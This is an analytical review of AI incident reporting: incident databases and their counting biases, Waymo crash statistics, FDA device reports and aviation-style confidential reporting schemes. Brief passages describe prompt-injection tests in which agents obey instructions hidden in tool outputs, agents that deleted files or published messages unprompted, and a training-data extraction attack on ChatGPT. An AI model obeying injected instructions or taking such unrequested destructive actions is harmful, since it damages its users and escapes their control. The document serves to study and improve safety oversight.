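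The same problem undermines the registry's most important apparent finding, that autonomy is dangerous. Among the 336 records, real harm occurred in 8% of those about assistants, 24% of those about partly autonomous agents and 54% of those about fully autonomous ones. But researchers and vendors looking for weaknesses supplied 76 of the 83 records about assistants, compared with 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous agents. Among events that surfaced in actual use, real harm occurred in six of seven records about assistants and 30 of 33 about fully autonomous agents.

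Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of sources. The large differences disappeared, leaving 42% for assistants, 34% for partly autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones. Some of these figures rest on very few records, so they don't show that autonomy is harmless. The registry can't be used to determine whether autonomy is harmful, because nobody knows how many agents of each kind were running without trouble.

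### Using the registry to check a security test

One record is enough to show that a kind of failure can happen, however rare it is. Kumar and colleagues used the registry in this way to examine InjecAgent, a well-known set of security tests for agents. InjecAgent combines 17 tools with 62 attacks to make 1,054 test cases. In each case, an attacker has hidden an instruction in what a tool returns, such as a web page or an email, and the agent fails if it obeys.

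The registry sorts events into 12 "attack surfaces", the kinds of product or component in which something went wrong. Of InjecAgent's cases, 434 correspond to office assistants, 434 to browser agents and 186 to coding agents. None correspond to the other nine surfaces, which include consumer chatbots and systems of several agents working together.

Each of the 1,054 tests also involves an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still delete its owner's files when no one is attacking it. The registry contains 92 failures without an attacker, including destructive commands that nobody had asked for and messages that an agent published on its own initiative. Of these 92 failures, 87 did real harm.

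InjecAgent was designed to test only hidden instructions, so passing it does not show that an agent is safe in general. The count of three surfaces depends on judgement, because InjecAgent runs its agents in a generic test program and Kumar and colleagues had to decide which real products each tool most resembled. The finding that InjecAgent has no cases without an attacker is stronger because it requires no such judgement. To fill that gap, testers would have to vary ordinary working conditions, such as an agent's permissions or how it recovers from an error, without adding an attacker.

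### What the pooled records show

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation grew as a share of reported incidents every year from 2021 to 2025. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for around half of reported incidents. The share of incidents that people caused intentionally also rose every year, while the share due to a system's lack of ability or robustness fell.

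These are changes in proportions, so a category's share can fall even as its count rises. Suppose a database gains 50 technical failures and 50 scams in one year, then 100 failures and 150 scams in the next. Technical failures have doubled, but their share has dropped from 50% to 40%. The MIT figures suggest that technical failures make up a shrinking share of the AI incidents the press reports, but they don't show that AI systems have become more reliable.

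Developers may have been slow to recognize the risk of fraud and manipulation. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 460,000 model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models on Hugging Face, and compared the risks listed there with real cases in the AI Incident Database. Developers concentrated on technical issues such as bias and safety and paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which were common among the real cases. Academic researchers mostly neglected these risks too. Scams using a fake celebrity or a cloned voice attract news coverage, so the database may exaggerate how common they are compared with less newsworthy failures, such as errors in an insurance office. Even so, these risks can deserve a mention on model cards.

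Popchanovska and colleagues studied responses to AI incidents, using one news article for each of 9,705 entries from three databases: 7,027 from the OECD's monitor, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 1,200 from the AI Incident Database. A language model listed the actions taken in response and sorted them into categories. Another model checked a sample of 375 extracted statements against the articles and found 87% faithful. Most of the others had lost a qualification such as "reportedly".

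The model identified at least one response in 6,902 entries. The rest cannot all count as ignored incidents, because the model also recorded no response when an article did not describe a real AI incident. It identified no response in 5% of entries from the AI Incident Database, where editors had screened the articles, and in 35% of entries from the OECD's monitor, which includes hazards that may not have required a response.

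Among the entries with a response, the most common single type was an investigation of the incident, which appeared in 30% to 43%, depending on the database. Courts, police or regulators acted in 34% to 45%. Companies restricted or withdrew a system in 20% to 25%, and 13% to 16% involved compensation or other financial and commercial measures. Open denial or refusal to act appeared in 3% to 4%.

These figures reflect news coverage as much as conduct. Lawsuits are public and make news, but engineers' quiet fixes seldom do. A company that stays silent until attention fades will rarely be recorded under denial. Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge both biases. They also note that they recorded what people reportedly did or promised, without checking whether anyone followed through or whether it helped.

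In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and the 4,743 reports attached to them. They found that having an identifiable culprit did not necessarily lead to more accountability. Whether anyone responded, and how, depended heavily on who had built the technology, who had been harmed and how badly. Richards and colleagues accept the criticism that press reports are a poor guide to technical causes, and argue that the database is more useful for studying how companies, victims and lawmakers behave after an incident. A lack of controversy over a case may also indicate whose harm the public expects someone to answer for.

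### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

The AI Incident Database is growing faster. It added 101 incident numbers between August and October 2025, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025). By Atherton's later counts, it added 108 in the next three months and 148 between May and July 2026. This 47% rise over nine months does not by itself show that AI is becoming more dangerous.

The count, though, is the product of several quantities:

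new records = uses × harmful failures per use × share of failures that someone publishes and an editor accepts

Only the middle term, the failure rate, measures how dangerous a use of AI is. If AI use rose 50% and the last term stayed the same, a 47% rise in records would mean that the failure rate had fallen slightly. None of these databases includes a measure of use, such as the miles driven that are used to calculate crash rates for self-driving cars.

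The last term also changes over time. Journalists pay more attention to AI in some months than in others, and a new kind of failure is more newsworthy than the hundredth example of an old one. The OECD notes that media coverage of incidents has recently grown but has become a smaller share of all AI news. That share is a useful check on alarming headlines, but it doesn't give the missing rate, because the number of articles about AI may grow much faster or more slowly than its use. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and is careful to describe shifts in coverage rather than in harms.

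Databases also change how they define and classify incidents. The AI Incident Database accepts or rejects reports under "adaptive criteria", a set of rules that grows as editors meet new cases. In November 2024 the OECD replaced its older classification software with language models, and it is still relabelling earlier entries to match. A jump in recorded incidents at such a point may come entirely from the new method. Comparing databases doesn't solve the problem, because the three main ones define incidents and harms in conflicting ways, according to CSET.

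Duplicates inflate totals when researchers combine databases. In 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The episode appears in both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. Popchanovska and colleagues did not remove such overlaps, so their 9,705 entries represent fewer than 9,705 events. Records also differ in how much harm they represent, since a crash and a scam with thousands of victims may each count once.

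Unreported events have the opposite effect. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, famous companies, spectacular events and stories in English to be over-represented. Harm inside private organisations, or to people whom journalists rarely interview, is more likely to go unreported.

Estimating the total number of AI incidents from the overlap between databases would give a figure that is too low, perhaps far too low. The method comes from biology, where researchers catch some fish, mark and release them, and then catch some more. If half the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the population. By the same logic, if two databases each held 1,000 incidents and shared 500, there would be about 2,000 in all. But the method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, and famous incidents are much more likely than obscure ones to be recorded in any database.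 Kumar and colleagues warn against drawing such conclusions from the duplicates in their registry for this reason.

### The search for precedents

The people who run the databases mostly agree with these criticisms. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to present incident counts as safety rates without a sound measure of how much the systems are used, and not to treat a lack of records as evidence that a sector or country has had no incidents. In their defence, they say they built the database for a different purpose. McGregor wanted developers to be able to look up earlier failures so they could avoid repeating them.

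An incident database can help organizations decide what to test even if it is incomplete or unrepresentative. A bank that plans to identify customers by their voices can search for incidents involving voice cloning, read the original reports and ask whether the same method would work on its own system. Editors make such searches easier by giving each record both specific and general tags, so that a crash involving a Waymo car also appears under automated driving systems. Ten similar records may be enough to justify a test, even if nobody knows how many other cases went unrecorded.

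McGregor has not always kept to this modest claim. In the same essay he calls the database "the world's standard measure of AI harms", and notes with satisfaction that *The Guardian* used its analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached an industrial scale. The word "measure" suggests that the database can quantify harms, which contradicts the guide for researchers that he co-wrote.

The defence also works better for some precedents than for others. The bank can learn from a news story how a criminal deceived a customer, because the victim can describe it. A team whose agent might delete files would want to know what permissions an earlier agent had and which safeguard failed. Kumar and colleagues looked for these details in 487 records. They could not establish from public sources how the safeguards had performed in 390 of the records, or what level of access the agent had to its tools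 in any of them.

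## Compulsory failure records for self-driving cars and medical devices

A regulator can demand reports of failures that no journalist would hear about. Two American agencies collect such reports on AI systems, one for cars and one for medical devices. Neither requires companies to disclose how much people use their products, so the reports alone are not enough to calculate a failure rate. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, voluntarily publishes the distance its cars travel, so researchers can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers.

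### What car companies have to report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first issued its Standing General Order in 2021, requiring the companies it names to report certain crashes. The order covers two kinds of system. Automated driving systems, such as Waymo's, do all the driving, at least under some conditions. Level 2 systems steer and control a car's speed while the driver watches the road. A company may have to report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, so the order still covers a system that hands control back just before impact.

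Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company has five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or injured or touched a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if any vehicle needed towing. Less serious crashes involving these systems go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. The five days start when the company hears of the crash, even if it hears from a lawsuit whose claims it disputes.

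Before this amendment took effect in June 2025, companies had one day to report serious crashes and also had to report trivial damage. One company reported a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. NHTSA also dropped most duplicate reports and the monthly reports from companies with nothing to report, according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the new version exempts some crashes and does little about companies that under-report. Because of the new threshold, a fall in reports after June 2025 would not show that the cars had become safer.

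The amended order runs for three years, until April 2028. NHTSA has also announced plans to propose a rule that would make the reporting requirements permanent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*. In May 2026 the agency sought approval to keep collecting the reports for another three years, with some changes.

Companies that are legally required to report crashes can report only the ones they know about. Waymo's cars record their own crashes in detail, but most cars with Level 2 systems belong to private owners, and some of these cars send little data back to the manufacturer. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with better data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more.

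### Waymo's crash rate and the human benchmark

*Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, is the latest peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. It covers 127 million miles that the cars drove without a human driver, up to September 2025, and makes the comparison in the four counties where Waymo had driven enough for statistical conclusions. The human figures came from 2023 crash records and from traffic data on how much people drove at different hours.

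Human drivers crashed most often between midnight and 4 a.m. Waymo's cars do more of their driving late at night and in crowded districts than the average driver does. People driving the same mix of places and hours would have had 1.41 to 1.71 times the average crash rate. Compared with that adjusted benchmark, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 86% fewer that set off an airbag and 90% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. Waymo's cars would still have had about 69% to 75% fewer injury crashes without the adjustment, which favours the company.

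All four authors work for Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, made an independent comparison using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They decided that 22% would or might have been reported. Counting only those crashes, driverless Waymos had 64, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same cities. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower.

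Both approaches find a lower injury crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers, but they use very different human benchmarks. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo puts it at 6.71 on its public safety page. Waymo gives more weight to the streets its cars use most and adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes, while Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area. Waymo's injury crash rate in the city is 76% lower than the human rate by Teoh and colleagues' figures and 90% lower by its own. Anyone quoting either percentage should say which benchmark it uses.

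Critics can also object that the average driver is too easy a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues accept that a fleet can crash less often than the average driver without being safe. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so researchers cannot calculate their crash rate.

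Another objection is that many of Waymo's cars are empty. In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was in the Waymo to be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated that this explains about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. Waymo replies that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. Empty cars may exaggerate the benefit to people inside the vehicle, but they cannot account for most of the fall in crashes.

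All these comparisons leave out freeways, and a good record on city streets is little evidence about problems that arise there. In November 2026 California ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways because of an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones.

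The result may not apply to other companies either, because they publish few or no mileage figures. Jang included them by comparing the types of crash instead of the rate. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the car in front about 12 times for every 100 times another car hit them, whereas human drivers do each equally often. But if a company's cars had every type of crash twice as often, the mix would be the same, so Jang's method cannot show whether its cars are safe.

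### Why deaths are harder to compare

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. If its true death rate is r per mile, the chance of such a clean record is:

e^(−rn)

If the death rate is r per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles falls to 5% when rn is about 3. Any rate above 3/n would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so statisticians treat 3/n as the 95% upper limit on the rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the limit is 3 deaths per 100 million miles.

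*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate for human drivers in the United States at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. A self-driving car company would need 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is below 1.2. A single death would raise the requirement to nearly 400 million miles.

The institute's study shows that a record without fatal crashes can be weak evidence of safety. Waymo had no fatal crashes in its 50 million miles, while human drivers in the same cities were in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash. The human rate counts every vehicle involved in a fatal crash, so it is not directly comparable with the national death rate.

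By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. In August, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault, so it would include a crash like this even if the Waymo did nothing wrong. The company says it still has too few miles to analyze deaths separately.

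The evidence on serious injuries is much better than the evidence on deaths, because serious injuries are more common. The figures imply that the self-driving cars had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance. This is strong evidence that the cars prevent severe crashes on the streets they use, and it makes a lower death rate likely.

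The 3/n rule also assumes that the risk stays the same and that one death does not make another more likely. Waymo keeps changing its software, so many of its miles were driven by versions it no longer uses. A new fault could also reach every car at once. Such correlated failures would make the number of deaths vary more, so a long clean record would be less reassuring.

### A fault that survived the update

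American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus is letting children on or off. In September 2025 a bystander in Atlanta filmed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. The school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras to catch drivers who pass illegally, found that Waymos had done so 19 times between the start of the school year and 20 November, or about one and a half times a week.

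None of these violations caused a crash, so the Standing General Order did not require Waymo to report them, and they had no effect on its crash rate. The regulator learned of the problem because someone happened to be filming, and the district in Austin could count the violations there because it had its own cameras.

Waymo had updated the software in all the affected cars by 17 November, and in December it formally recalled 3,067 of them for the fault. But the violations continued, and by mid-January the district had counted at least 24. The National Transportation Safety Board found that in one January case, the car had stopped and prompted a remote worker to check whether the bus's warning signals were on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past.

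The district's police said that 98% of people who receive one ticket for passing a bus never receive another, and complained that Waymo did not seem to be learning. The comparison is a little unfair, because a fleet meets far more school buses than one person does. A proper comparison would need the number of times Waymos met a stopped bus and waited, but the ability to update every car at once is still an advantage only if the update works.

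### What Cruise left out

Waymo's crash figures depend on its own reports, and Cruise, a driverless car company that General Motors owned, has shown how misleading such reports can be. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's first report to NHTSA and a fuller one ten days after the crash both omitted the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Staff played a video of the crash at those meetings without pointing out the dragging, and a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing it. California's motor vehicle department said it learned of the dragging from another government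 agency.

The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. The order was useful here because a false report had legal consequences and because officials had a written account to compare with the footage, though someone still had to make the comparison.

Less dramatic omissions are common. Companies fill in set fields on the form, such as whether an airbag opened, and also describe the crash in their own words. Jang found that at least 18% of the descriptions of airbag crashes never mentioned the airbag, and that when the report named a police agency, at least 46% of the descriptions never mentioned the police. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but a language model given only the companies' descriptions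 reached the same conclusion in just seven.

Researchers who rely on the descriptions will partly reproduce the company's point of view, though the descriptions don't prove dishonesty, since the facts were elsewhere on the same form. The fields can mislead too. A tow, for example, is a poor sign of a severe crash, because companies tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, however slight the damage. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed towing and 159 in which the other vehicle did, even though the other driver usually hit the automated car.

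### Reports on AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports on all kinds of medical devices in a database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. Manufacturers usually have 30 days to report that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, while doctors and patients can choose whether to report.

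*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 reports on devices that use machine learning, from 2015 to October 2021. Someone had been harmed in 16% of them, and another 66% described a hazard that could have caused harm. In 82%, the main contributor was a problem with the data going into the device, such as a failed scan, rather than with how the algorithm processed good data. Only 7% of the reports concerned mistakes people made in using a device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm.

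Readers of medical device reports often cannot tell whether AI played any part in the problem. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports on devices with AI functions. They judged that 25% might be related to the AI and that 35% contained too little information to decide.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined about 950 devices that the FDA authorised between 2010 and 2023. There was roughly one report per device on average, but a handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports, so most devices had none. That could mean that they work well, that few hospitals use them or that nobody notices when they are wrong.

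A rise in reports is just as hard to interpret. *As AI enters the operating room* (Reuters, 2026) describes a navigation system for sinus surgery. The FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports of malfunctions or injuries before the manufacturer added AI in 2021, and at least 100 afterward. The increase justifies an investigation, but without the number of operations in each period, it cannot show that the AI made surgery more dangerous.

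### Why wrong answers rarely become reports

The FDA defines a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its specifications or perform as intended. This definition works well for a pump that stops but badly for software that is supposed to find 90% of tumours, because the software can miss one in ten and still do what its manufacturer promised. A missed tumour may also go unnoticed for years, and by then the patient's new doctor may not know that software read the original scan. If a radiologist catches the error at the time, the patient is not harmed and the hospital does not have to report it.

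Gradual decline is harder still to spot. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner and the share of tumours the software finds drops from 90% to 80%. If ten patients in every thousand have a tumour, the software will now miss two of them instead of one. Each miss looks like an expected error, so no single case would prompt a report of declining performance. To detect the change, the hospital would have to follow up thousands of patients and compare the software's results with what doctors eventually found. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public for advice on how to measure AI devices' performance in everyday use, including how to detect this kind of drift.

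## Voluntary and confidential reporting

Most failures, such as Waymos passing stopped school buses, fall below the legal threshold for mandatory reporting. Regulators often learn of them only if a witness chooses to report them, and witnesses may have good reasons to keep quiet. American aviation has collected such reports for fifty years by promising to protect the people who submit them, and many proposals for AI incident reporting start from its example.

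### How pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

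The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) the following year. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA handed the work to the space agency NASA, which has no power over them. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers can send reports. The system has received more than two million reports, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025).

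A pilot who has climbed past an assigned altitude, for example, describes what happened and why. At least two analysts with aviation experience read the report, and they may call the pilot with questions. They then return the part of the form with the pilot's name, stamped with the date, and keep no copy. Before the account goes into a public database, they remove the names of people and companies and make dates and other details that could identify the flight less specific. If the report describes a hazard that other crews might meet, such as a misleading chart, NASA sends an alert to the FAA or whoever else can fix it, but it cannot order anyone to act.

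The FAA makes two promises in return. It will not use a report as evidence against the person who sent it. If it learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. This second promise holds only if the pilot reported within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently and has had no other violation in the past five years. Neither promise covers accidents or crimes. The stamped strip proves that the pilot reported in time, so a pilot who suspects that a controller noticed the wrong altitude has a selfish reason to write to NASA that week.

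This incentive is one reason NASA warns against using the reports to measure how often something happens. People who fear punishment, or who know about the scheme, are more likely to report. NASA does not check most accounts, and two people may describe the same event. If a year's reports describe 800 distinct events of one kind, at least about 800 probably happened, but the true number could be 1,000 or 100,000. Reports may increase from one year to the next only because controllers have better equipment for detecting pilots at the wrong altitude. NASA considers the written accounts more valuable than the totals, because a pilot can explain why a mistake seemed reasonable at the time.

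### What nine industries do

Wei and Heim wanted to know which parts of schemes like this one would suit general-purpose AI, so they reviewed the literature on reporting in nine safety-critical American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. From this they derived seven choices that the designer of any scheme has to make, and classified existing schemes by them. The last column of the table applies these choices to ASRS.

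| Choice | Options | ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning, or holding someone accountable | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims or outsiders, to a regulator or another body | Aviation staff, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the harm has developed | Hazard, exposure to a hazard, near miss or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses |
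| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What follows a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts and a public database |

Whether a reporting scheme aims for learning or accountability limits most of its other design choices. Few schemes pursue both, because people soon report less to a regulator that fines them for what they admit. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that AI may need several schemes with one goal each. In aviation, the FAA already runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of staff, alongside compulsory reporting.

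Several reporting schemes together catch more incidents than one alone. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the FAA learned of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that also came from other sources. Compulsory schemes also tend to neglect near misses, which are another source of information. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

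The Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS for rail, with NASA again receiving the reports, but by 2022 only 23 of about 800 American railroads had joined. Some later left because they thought the scheme was ineffective. A trusted, neutral recipient is therefore not enough to make a reporting scheme work. One important difference is that a pilot can report to NASA without the airline's approval, whereas a railway worker can use the rail scheme only if the employer has signed up and agreed not to punish workers for what they report. After a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, the largest freight railroads promised to join under pressure from Washington, and the first of them began a limited trial the next year.

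Wei and Heim compare the designs of reporting systems but do not measure how much safer each one made its industry. They chose only industries with well-established reporting, so their study cannot show which features made those systems succeed. They also do not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits. They doubt that the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) would suit AI.

### Who would report an AI's mistake?

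The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) protects people who report errors because the person who erred usually knows what happened and is afraid to say so. An AI model cannot lose a licence, and its activity log may contain a fuller account than any pilot could give. The people who hold the log and the people who discover the failure might still be afraid to report it, and the two groups need different kinds of protection.

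A company fears lawsuits, regulators and competitors. In December 2026 the Justice Department told companies that it would prosecute misconduct involving AI and that they should detect and fix problems quickly (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). A prompt, candid report could show that a company did so, but it could also show how long engineers had known about a fault. The FAA's first promise suggests a compromise in which lawmakers would stop regulators and plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but leave them free to demand the logs and emails behind it. The company would be no worse off for having reported, and an injured person would lose little.

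The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, its director, Meserole (2026), asked Congress for clear guidance on what security information members can share with one another under antitrust and export control law. He also wanted to know when the government might have to publish what companies tell it in confidence.

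Removing names would protect an AI company much less than it protects a pilot. A report about a missed altitude could have come from any of hundreds of thousands of people. If one of the Forum's six members sends the others an anonymous report, each recipient can rule itself out, which leaves five candidates. If the model described is plainly not Meta's, recipients other than Meta have only four. The details that make a report useful, such as how the company had set up a test, may well identify the sender.

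Employees who report a failure that their company has decided not to disclose risk being dismissed, or sued for revealing confidential information. They need a ban on retaliation, legal permission to share what they know and someone outside the company to tell. Labour unions help to run some of the FAA's reporting programmes for aviation staff, but Wei and Heim note that the AI industry has virtually no unions. Wei and Heim also found that people fear exposure even in schemes that never ask for a name, so a promise of confidentiality alone may not persuade many engineers to report.

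Users have less to fear, and mostly need an obvious place to report. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had reported problems with products had told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. If people report AI problems the same way, a patient whose clinic's chatbot gives dangerous advice will complain to the clinic, and the complaint will reach the company that trained the model only if the clinic forwards it. A user's conversation may also contain medical or family details, so whoever receives it should be allowed to pass on the relevant parts and required to remove the rest.

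### Flaws that outsiders find

In 2023, outside researchers found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat one word forever, sometimes stopped and produced passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. But a company's terms of service may forbid such tests, and a researcher who reports a flaw may lose access to the system or face a lawsuit.

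*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three remedies, borrowed mostly from software security. Researchers would describe each flaw on a standard form and follow agreed rules about what they may do while testing. Companies would accept reports of a wide range of flaws, not only security holes, and promise not to punish or sue researchers who act in good faith. A shared centre would pass each report to every company that the flaw might affect. This last step matters because a trick that works on one company's chatbot often works on its rivals' too, and the researcher who finds it may not know whom else to tell.

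Flaw disclosure is easier to start than incident reporting because a flaw is a condition that researchers can report before it has hurt anyone, and no victim or embarrassed employee has to come forward. *To Err is AI*, by McGregor and colleagues, describes a trial in August 2024 in which 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from the model's safety programme judged the reports and paid for those that showed a need to change the model's public documentation. The trial is good evidence that outsiders will send reports if they have permission and a small reward, but the result may not apply to commercial companies, since the institute had invited the criticism and was not selling the model.

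The AI Vulnerability Database, run by volunteers, collects reports of flaws from the public and publishes them. Wei and Heim think that it and the volunteer incident databases both lack support from industry and government. Companies and officials around the world use one numbered list of known software security flaws, called CVE. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) notes repeated requests for something similar in AI, including from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Software flaws suit a list because engineers can usually reproduce and patch them. A flaw that makes a model misbehave in 2% of runs is harder to describe, and the company may never be able to confirm that it has fixed it.

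### Exchanges between companies and governments

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum have signed an agreement to share information with each other. According to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), it covers flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The members limited the agreement to risks to national security and public safety, so an update that makes a chatbot flatter its users would probably fall outside it. Meserole wants such channels to carry a few important warnings rather than a lot of technical detail. That would keep them readable, but they could miss patterns across hundreds of minor events, which ASRS exists to find.

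MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, opened a broader scheme in October 2024. Organisations can report attacks on AI systems and other failures, and MITRE removes identifying details before sharing the reports with trusted members. The scheme draws on MITRE's experience of running a similar exchange of safety data for airlines. In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a guide to the voluntary sharing of information about AI security incidents.

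There is little public evidence of how much companies use these channels. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, described the use of the Forum's agreement as unclear. Secrecy explains some of this, since a confidential channel that worked well might leave no public trace. But ASRS is confidential too, and NASA publishes the number of reports and the reports themselves. In the best-documented case of one AI company learning from another's failure, Anthropic searched its own test runs after the Hugging Face attack, following a public admission.

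Federal guidance from October 2026 recommends more openness. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The last three are to coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. The agencies also want companies to create a channel for receiving incident reports from outsiders. In July, such a channel might have helped Hugging Face and OpenAI connect their separate investigations sooner.

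None of the three agencies regulates AI companies, which by Wei and Heim's reasoning should make them easier for companies to confide in. However, the White House has weakened that advantage. The day before the guidance appeared, its AI task force put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents, as Hoefer describes. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning to AI companies: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." A company that hears both the guidance and this warning cannot easily tell whether a report will be treated as help or as a confession. The arrangements are also unfinished. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants in May 2026, and its report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still listed the sharing of incident information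 as future work in November.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six governments and ten companies signed that month, includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the call sets no deadlines, and neither the United States nor China signed it. Google and Meta did not sign either, although both belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

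### Protection or compulsion?

People who want more reports disagree about why there are so few. Some think companies would report failures candidly if the law protected them. Others expect companies to stay silent about anything embarrassing until the law forces them to report it.

Those who favour protection can point to ASRS and medicine. In a survey of healthcare workers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. The survey measured intentions rather than behaviour, but the result fits McGregor's complaint that AI companies avoid the word "incident" for fear of lawsuits. Compulsion can also backfire, because companies that expect a report to end up in court may keep fewer records and so have less to report. For such reasons, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends a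 safe harbour, a rule that shields companies from liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme.

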